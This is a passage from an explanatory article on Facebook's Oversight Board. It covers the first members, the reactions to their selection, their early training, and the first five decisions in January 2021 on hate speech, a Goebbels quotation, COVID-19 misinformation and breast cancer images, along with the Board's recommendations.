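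| Latin America and the Caribbean | Catalina Botero-Marino (co-chair), Colombian law dean and former special rapporteur for freedom of expression; Ronaldo Lemos, Brazilian law professor |
| Europe | Helle Thorning-Schmidt (co-chair), former prime minister of Denmark; Alan Rusbridger, former editor of *The Guardian*; András Sajó, former judge of the European Court of Human Rights |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei, human rights lawyer; Maina Kiai, Kenyan human rights lawyer; Julie Owono, head of the digital rights group Internet Sans Frontières |
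| Middle East and North Africa | Tawakkol Karman, Yemeni activist and Nobel Peace Prize winner; Emi Palmor, former director general of Israel's justice ministry |
| Central and South Asia | Nighat Dad, Pakistani digital rights advocate; Sudhir Krishnaswamy, head of an Indian law school |
| Asia Pacific and Oceania | Endy Bayuni, Indonesian journalist; Katherine Chen, Taiwanese communications professor; Nicolas Suzor, Australian law professor |

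The first members spoke at least 29 languages among them, according to *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (Clegg, 2020). Their professions were less varied. More than half were lawyers or taught law, although many people in the consultation had urged Facebook not to let legal experts dominate. Some members had pressed for outside review well before they joined. Suzor, for example, had helped to write the Santa Clara Principles.

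Board members worked part-time, and Facebook did not disclose their pay. Klonick later reported six-figure salaries for about 15 hours a week. Bloomberg had earlier estimated 15 hours a month, a figure Accountable Tech repeated. At that rate, members would have had little time for difficult cases.

The four co-chairs made their case for the Board in *The New York Times* on the day of the announcement. They described it as "independent of Facebook", according to *The Independent*, with members who would follow their own judgment and not the company's interests. They admitted they could rule on very few of the thousands of cases they expected each year. They would look for those that had real-world effects, mattered to public debate and raised questions about Facebook's policies. Their examples were the line between satire and hate speech, graphic images after a tragedy, and manipulated content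 posted by public figures.

In its own announcement, the Oversight Board supported the claim of independence by noting that many members had publicly criticized Facebook. Its account of the selection also differed slightly from Clegg's. The board said the co-chairs had "assumed responsibility" for interviewing and approving the other members, in partnership with Facebook, while Clegg wrote that the co-chairs had been "working with us" to select them.

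### Reactions to the names

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called the Board a "special censorship committee" and an argument for breaking up Facebook. In *New Facebook Oversight Board Will Handle Tricky Moderation*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Soave (2020) thought this was a misrepresentation, since members with backgrounds in civil and human rights might well leave up more speech than Facebook's staff did. But he worried that only five of the twenty members were American, because even strong defenders of free expression in other countries tend to give it less weight than Americans do. People who wanted a global Board could complain that there were too many Americans, who held a quarter of the seats and half of the co-chair posts.

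Some Facebook employees were angry about McConnell because he had defended the Boy Scouts' right to exclude gay people in a Supreme Court case in 2000. Zoe Darmé, who had run the consultation and had since left the company, questioned whether someone who had argued that case could serve on the Board. She said people inside and outside Facebook had expected members who respected the rights of gay and transgender people. Harris replied to such objections that most of the world was "much more ideologically conservative than Menlo Park", the Californian town where Facebook has its headquarters. A Board without conservatives would have been hard to defend as a Board for all of Facebook's users, but that is a reason to include conservatives, not necessarily McConnell.

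Some Republicans thought the list was too liberal. In the months before the announcement, conservative groups had sent Facebook their own suggestions, which sometimes included Ivanka Trump and the president's sons. A person familiar with the process told Klonick that the aim was to "either fill this board with Trump-supporting conservatives or kill it". Shortly after the announcement, Donald Trump called Zuckerberg to complain. He was especially angry about Karlan, who had testified against him during his first impeachment. Zuckerberg listened and told him the members had been chosen for their qualifications.

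Facebook did not replace any members. The account of the call relies on an unnamed source, and Trump declined to comment on it, but the list shows that the pressure failed. Trump evidently saw Zuckerberg as the person to call about the Board's membership. Under the charter, Zuckerberg could no longer dismiss anyone, but he could still have used Facebook's role in choosing later members to please the president.

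Several people had refused to be considered. Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, feared that Facebook would use membership to co-opt academics and advocates who would otherwise criticize it more. Owono was also critical of the company, but she wanted to join because she thought it was doing "a terrible job on hate speech" in places that were already tense. Thorning-Schmidt wanted to be sure that the Board would be independent and that Facebook would follow its decisions, so she met Zuckerberg and asked for his word. "I had to hear it from Mark Zuckerberg myself," she told Klonick. "And he said yes."

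Jaffer's fear was reasonable, because members took on confidentiality duties and a stake in the Board's reputation. But if every serious critic had refused to join, Facebook would have had to fill the Board with people sympathetic to it.

### Learning the job from Facebook

The members first met over Zoom in April 2020, before the public knew their names. Facebook employees who had worked on the project cried and took a screenshot. Training sessions followed, with icebreakers and trust exercises. In one, members showed pictures that represented turning points in their lives. Samples said it was crucial that the members be able to "get along well enough to disagree," and that it was still unknown whether they could.

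Facebook assigned the reading, and its employees sat in on early meetings and practice deliberations. One member, whom Klonick does not name, dismissed some of the texts as "just P.R. crap from Facebook" and thought it absurd to learn about the company from the people the Board was supposed to oversee. After members complained, the Board stopped inviting Facebook's employees to its meetings. The members needed some teaching from the company, because nobody else knew its enforcement system as well, but they had less need of its staff at practice deliberations.

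Preparation was slow. Greene said in mid-May that the Board was unlikely to hear cases that summer. In June the members were still working out how to work together, and they had not yet trained on the software Facebook was building for handling cases. Accountable Tech pointed out that Facebook had not named the individual trustees who were supposed to formally appoint the members. The members had not adopted the bylaws either.

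### The "looting" post

In late May 2020, as protests against police violence spread across the United States, Trump threatened to send in the military. "When the looting starts, the shooting starts," he wrote on Twitter and Facebook. Twitter put a warning on the message for glorifying violence. Facebook left it up without a warning, and Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with Trump's words but people should be able to see them. Employees staged a virtual walkout, and some suggested giving the case to the Board.

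The Board was three weeks old and could not yet take cases. Users could not have appealed anyway, because Facebook had left the post up. Suzor still proposed a meeting of all the members, who argued for two hours. Several wanted to confront Zuckerberg or publish a condemnation. Others feared that taking a side would cost the Board its legitimacy with half the country. "Moralistic ranting is not going to make a difference," Samples told Klonick, but he said an institution that slowly answered hard questions might. Greene summed up the general feeling as not now, perhaps never, and certainly not before the Board had begun its real work.

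The members decided not to comment on Trump's post. In a statement on 3 June, the Board said only that it was "not in an immediate position to make decisions" on such issues. A ruling would have needed a panel, a submission from Facebook and written reasons, and the members had none of these. Without them, a condemnation would have carried no more weight than any other opinion about Trump. But the Board was not yet hearing cases mainly because of Facebook's delays, so the company faced the controversy without the outside check it had promised for 2019.

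Critics soon targeted the members personally. That June, Accountable Tech bought Facebook advertisements showing their names and photographs. One read, "Pam Karlan: speak up or step down." Another urged people to tell McConnell not to be complicit.

In September Carole Cadwalladr, a British journalist who had helped expose the Cambridge Analytica affair, announced a rival group of critics called the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Its 25 members included the writer Shoshana Zuboff, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a former president of Estonia, and the heads of the NAACP and the Anti-Defamation League, two American civil rights organizations. The group had no power over posts, but it could criticize Facebook immediately and on any subject, including those outside the official Board's scope. Facebook complained that the group was undermining its efforts.

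### Research on the selection

Scholars have remained interested in the choice of experts over elected members or ordinary users. *Expertise and Participation in the Facebook Oversight Board* (2023) argues that members present themselves as apolitical, as if human rights experts merely translated universal principles into rules for social media. It proposes that the Board instead seek legitimacy by involving civil society more widely. In *Learning From Mistakes* (2023), Frazier examined the Board's structure and expansion plans, which had attracted less attention than its rulings. Frazier and Klonick have also worked on an essay about selection, *Selecting for Oversight*, which Klonick's August 2025 CV listed as forthcoming in 2026.

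## The first cases and the decisions of January 2021

Facebook began accepting appeals to the Board in October 2020, ten months after the deadline Zuckerberg had set for a working body. Klonick reports that only a random five percent of users could appeal at first, and that the rest gained access over the following month. Harris (2020) said in *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* that Facebook releases all its products in waves like this to keep them stable. Users could still appeal only against removals, but he pointed out that Facebook could "from Day 1" refer posts it had left up.

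### From 20,000 appeals to six cases

Before the launch, Klonick roughly estimated how many appeals the Board would receive. In the second and third quarters of 2019, 30.8 million posts and other items, about 170,000 a day, stayed down even after an appeal to Facebook. If users appealed one percent of those to the Board, it would receive 1,700 appeals a day.

The estimate turned out somewhat low. By 1 December 2020, when many users had only just gained access, the board had received more than 20,000 appeals (Oversight Board, 2020). By 28 January the total had passed 150,000, or about 2,200 a day in between. According to the Nigerian Tribune's *Meta receives more than a million appeals over removed posts*, the board had received 1.1 million cases by the end of 2021, an average of about 2,600 a day, and only 47 of them came from the company.

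The Board chose five of the first 20,000 user appeals and added one referral from Facebook. It used much the same criteria that the co-chairs had described in May.

The Board lost one of its six cases within two days. A user had posted a screenshot of tweets by Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister of Malaysia, who had written that Muslims had a right to kill millions of French people. The user wanted to draw attention to his "horrible words", but Facebook removed the screenshot as hate speech. The user had posted it as a comment on another person's post, and the appeal ended when that person deleted the post and the comment with it. Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Violence Against French People* (2020) defended users' right to delete their content and predicted that the Board would lose other cases this way.

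To replace it, the Board accepted a second referral from Facebook, about a picture of a man with a sheathed sword, posted in a group for Indian Muslims. According to the Board's *Announcement of Case*, hashtags under the picture called the French president "the devil". The Board decided this case after the first five, and a majority voted to restore the post.

All seven cases, including the two referrals, concerned content that Facebook had removed, despite Harris's assurance about posts left up. The appeals were also a poor guide to where users had problems. The Board later wrote that people in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East probably had more trouble with Facebook than people in regions where users appealed more often.

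Anyone could comment on the cases, but at first only for seven days. CGO's *Facebook's "Dangerous Individuals and Organizations" Policy*, by scholars at a research center in Utah, criticized the Board's case descriptions as too thin for a meaningful discussion. Of the 90 comments on the five cases decided in January, at least 53 came from the United States and Canada. Only one comment on the Myanmar case came from Asia Pacific and Oceania. The Oversight Board said it was considering longer descriptions and more time for comments. It relied partly on commissioned research and translators for knowledge of the countries involved.

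### Facebook's text or human rights

The Board published its first five decisions on 28 January 2021. It overturned four removals and upheld one. In each case it tested the removal against international human rights standards as well as Facebook's own rules and Values.

For the human rights question, the Board turned to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must meet three conditions. People must be able to tell from the rule what it forbids (legality). The restriction must serve a recognized purpose, such as public health or the rights of others (legitimate aim). It must also go no further than that purpose requires (necessity and proportionality). The treaty binds states and not companies, so the Board applied it through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary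 framework that Facebook accepted.

The members disagreed about how far to take the charter's brief mention of human rights norms. Klonick compares their disagreement to that between American judges who keep to the words of the Constitution and those who let its meaning develop. "Our job is to ask, 'What does the text mean?'" said one member, who thought the Board would have little legitimacy if it started making things up. Others wanted to push back against harmful policies. Nicolas Suzor said he had worried that the decisions would be limited to the facts of each case, "but people are brave".

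The disagreement mattered in the case about a slur. It did not affect the four reversals, because in those cases the Board found that Facebook had broken both its own rules and human rights standards.

### Two rulings on hate speech

In November 2020, during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a user posted what were said to be old photographs of churches in Baku. The user wrote in Russian that Armenians had built the city and that their heritage there had been destroyed, and called Azerbaijanis "taziki". The word means "washbowls" but is also a play on an ethnic slur. The post received more than 45,000 views before Facebook removed it as hate speech.

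According to the Oversight Board's *Armenians in Azerbaijan*, independent linguists agreed that the word was a slur. The user had put a full stop after each letter, apparently to get the word past Facebook's software, and the Board inferred from this that the user knew it was forbidden. The post clearly broke the Community Standards, so a panel that considered only those standards would have had little left to discuss.

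Members disagreed about whether removing the post was proportionate. Klonick reports that some found it strange to use the hate speech rule against a complaint about a dominant group. Outside experts had told the panel that persecuted groups often use offensive language in their struggle for equality. The majority thought that dehumanizing slurs could accumulate during a war and lead to violence, and that a warning label would not give enough protection. One minority thought these risks were too remote and wanted Facebook to consider milder measures. Another thought that comparing people to an object was offensive but not dehumanizing.

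In the Myanmar case, a user in a Burmese discussion group posted two photographs of a Syrian toddler who had drowned in 2015. The user asked why Muslims had reacted so little to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, compared with the killings in France over cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad, and implied that the child might have grown up to be an extremist. Facebook removed the post because of one sentence, which it translated as a claim that something was wrong with Muslims psychologically. Facebook's rules forbid general claims that a religious group is mentally deficient.

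The Oversight Board's *Myanmar post about Muslims* translates the line differently, as "[t]hose male Muslims have something wrong in their mindset." The Board read the post as a whole and took it as a comment on inconsistent reactions to events in France and China. Its advisers said that hatred of Muslims was common and sometimes severe in Myanmar, but that claims of mental illness were not a significant part of it. No member formally dissented, although some found the remarks about the child insensitive. The photographs were to return behind a warning screen.

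Facebook had argued that speech short of incitement can still set off violence where the risks are severe. The Board accepted that online hatred in Myanmar had been linked to possible genocide and called the company's caution understandable. But it saw no threat to identifiable people in the post and doubted that removing it would protect anyone.

The Myanmar decision is hard to reconcile with the ruling on the slur. In the slur case, the majority considered the combined effect that many such posts could have, while in the Myanmar case the Board concentrated on the harm from a single post. Facebook's rules offer a reason for the difference, since they ban slurs outright and the Burmese sentence had more than one plausible meaning. Still, the Board conceded that the sentence on its own might look like an insulting generalization, so the decision depended heavily on the translation and on how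 much weight to give the rest of the post.

### The Goebbels quotation

In October 2020, an American user reshared a two-year-old post after a prompt from Facebook's "memory" function. The post contained a quotation, wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotion instead of intellect and about truth being unimportant. The user meant it as a comparison with Donald Trump's presidency, and friends' comments suggested that they understood this. Facebook removed the post under its rule against praising or supporting dangerous individuals and organizations.

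Facebook told the Board that it treats any quotation from a person on its list of dangerous individuals as support for that person, unless the user makes another purpose clear. Its moderators look only at the post, not the comments below it. None of this was clear from the public rules, and Facebook did not publish the list. The Board found in *Nazi quote* (2021) that the quotation did not promote Nazi ideology and that the policy failed the legality test.

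The CGO scholars objected that enforcing the policy against a "memory" damaged Facebook's credibility, since the company had suggested sharing it. Facebook's argument about scale was stronger, because moderators cannot study the background of every post. The Board accepted that moderators might sometimes have to remove posts that lacked context. It recommended that Facebook tell users how to make their purpose clear, so that moderators would have the context without having to investigate.

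### Imminent harm and the French post

Facebook itself chose the French case as an example of how hard it is to moderate misinformation in a pandemic. A user had posted a video in a public COVID-19 group with more than 500,000 members. The user attacked the French medicines agency for refusing to authorize the anti-malarial drug hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin. The user described this treatment, which the Marseille microbiologist Didier Raoult promoted, as a cure that was saving lives elsewhere. The post received about 50,000 views.

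Facebook's rule covered misinformation that contributed to a risk of imminent physical harm. The company concluded that the post contributed to imminent harm, reasoning that health authorities knew of no cure and that people who believed in one might ignore precautions or medicate themselves. It also cited the death of someone who had swallowed a chemical used in aquariums.

The Oversight Board objected that Facebook had treated every false claim about a cure as an imminent danger. *Claimed COVID cure* lists what the company should have examined: the speaker's status and credibility, the post's reach, its exact words, and whether vulnerable readers could easily get the supposed treatment. People can act at once on a claim that bleach cures the virus, but in France they needed a prescription for the two drugs, and the user was asking the government to change its policy, not telling readers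 to take anything.

The Board did not fully apply its own test. It named reach as a factor but never discussed in its analysis how the group's size affected the risk. It noted that the group might include French speakers in other countries, where French prescription rules would not apply, and faulted Facebook for providing no evidence about them. Facebook bore the burden of proof, which largely decided the case.

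The rule also failed the legality test. Facebook had not defined "misinformation" and had announced changes in different parts of its website without adding them to the Community Standards. One announcement covered posts that "could contribute" to imminent harm, while the rule covered those that did contribute. On necessity, the Board asked why a milder measure would not have worked. Facebook replied that removal was its only measure for imminent harm, but did not justify that policy.

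The published decision contains no dissent, but a member told Klonick that the panel had disagreed. Members who had lived in places with a lot of COVID-19 disinformation supported the removal, because they thought the pandemic justified decisive action. Others worried about censoring a political argument and thought that even mistaken challenges could help science advance.

There is a good argument for the members who supported Facebook. A threat of violence may lead to an attack within hours, but false beliefs about medicine can harm many people slowly, and a single post is rarely the cause. A strict test of imminence will miss much of that harm. The Board recommended that Facebook respond to posts whose danger was real but not imminent with labels linking to health authorities, limits on sharing, and lower ranking. It also wanted users to be able to appeal these measures.

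Facebook agreed that its policies "could be clearer" and promised to publish new ones. But in a statement quoted by Gephardt Daily, it defended its approach to removing misinformation, which it said followed extensive consultation with scientists.

### The breast cancer pictures

In October 2020 a Brazilian user posted a pink image on Instagram for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. The image contained eight photographs showing symptoms of the disease, five of which included uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules allowed such pictures when they raised awareness of breast cancer, but software removed the post after failing to recognize the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the image.

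The user appealed to Facebook without success and then to the Board. After the Board chose the case, Facebook admitted its mistake and restored the post in early December. Facebook publicly welcomed the Board's review, but in its submission it asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that the charter allowed appeals only where people "disagree" with Facebook's decision and that nobody now disagreed.

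The Board refused, holding in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that the user and Facebook only had to disagree at the time the user finished Facebook's own appeals process. Otherwise the company could escape review by correcting its mistakes after the Board pointed them out. The user had also missed the whole October campaign, which no later correction could undo. A ruling could affect other posts and explain why the removal had been wrong.

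Douek had asked a year earlier who would decide what the charter meant. Here the Board did, rejecting Facebook's interpretation in a case where the company had little to lose by accepting the decision. The Nigerian Tribune reported that by the end of 2021 the Board had shortlisted 130 cases, and that the company had admitted its mistake at the outset in 51 of them. Under Facebook's interpretation of the charter, the company could have prevented the Board from ruling on all 51.

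Facebook also wanted the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a machine had made the decision, but the Board thought the method mattered. It accepted that Facebook needed software to find forbidden content and, in cases such as child abuse, to remove it quickly. But it thought software that handled context poorly would remove too much if nobody checked its decisions. Because the rules treated women's nipples differently from men's, the mistakes would also mainly affect women. Facebook did not tell users when software had removed their posts, and it could not promise that a person would review every appeal.

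Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, argued that the removal was not an isolated incident and blamed a policy of removing nudity by default, with few exceptions. Better software would not fully address that objection, and the Board left the general ban on female nipples in place.

### Were the rulings too lenient?

*First Batch of Facebook Oversight Board Decisions Has Been Released*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, described the rulings as relatively protective of speech, though not always as protective as American constitutional law would be. The Board reversed Facebook in four of the five cases, but it had picked difficult cases, so the result gives no estimate of how often Facebook's moderators were wrong. Every case was also a removal, which meant the Board could correct Facebook only by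 restoring a post, and the rulings provide no information about harmful posts that moderators had left up.

A week before these decisions, the Board had accepted a far more prominent case from Facebook. The company asked whether it should keep Trump off its platforms indefinitely after his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January.

### The nine recommendations

The Board attached nine policy recommendations to four of the decisions. It made none in the Myanmar case.

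| Case | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Slur against Azerbaijanis | Tell users which specific rule they broke |
| Breast cancer pictures | Tell users when software removes a post, offer human review, improve the software and audit its decisions; bring Instagram's guidelines into line with the Community Standards |
| Goebbels quotation | Tell users which specific rule they broke; explain terms such as "praise" and "support"; publish the list of dangerous individuals and organizations, or at least examples |
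| French COVID-19 post | Put the rules on health misinformation in one place and define the terms; use milder measures when harm is not imminent; publish a report on enforcement during the pandemic |

The number nine understates what the Board was asking for. The two recommendations on the breast cancer pictures alone contained nine separate requests.

Facebook replied on 25 February, two days before its 30-day deadline. It had already restored the Goebbels post, and Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote* records that the company committed to act on the recommendations in that case. Other proposals had less success. After a feasibility study, the company declined to guarantee human review for everyone whose post its software removed for nudity. The Oversight Board noted this refusal in a later case about a breast self-examination post, which the company had again removed by mistake and restored only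 when the Board intervened. In a case about lockdowns in Brazil, the Board repeated its request for milder measures against COVID-19 misinformation.

In the third quarter of 2022, the Board reported that Meta had fully or partly implemented 27 percent of its recommendations, up from 21 percent in the previous quarter, according to IT World Canada. Such percentages are hard to interpret because a small change of wording counts the same as a new appeals system, and because the figure is lowered by recent recommendations that Meta has not had time to act on.

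More recent accounts emphasize how many users the changes reached. After the Board ruled on an altered video of President Biden, Meta began labeling content made or changed with AI. Users viewed more than 360 million labeled items in 29 days in October 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* counted more than 7.1 million Facebook users who became eligible over three months to have penalties removed through education about the rules. Both figures come from organizations with an interest in showing that the Board works, and neither measures whether Facebook made better decisions.

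In an outside assessment titled *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) credited the Board with meaningful independence from Meta, real reforms to Meta's moderation systems, and new information about processes the company had kept hidden. As her title suggests, she was much less impressed by the promise that the Board would make Meta's power over speech legitimate.
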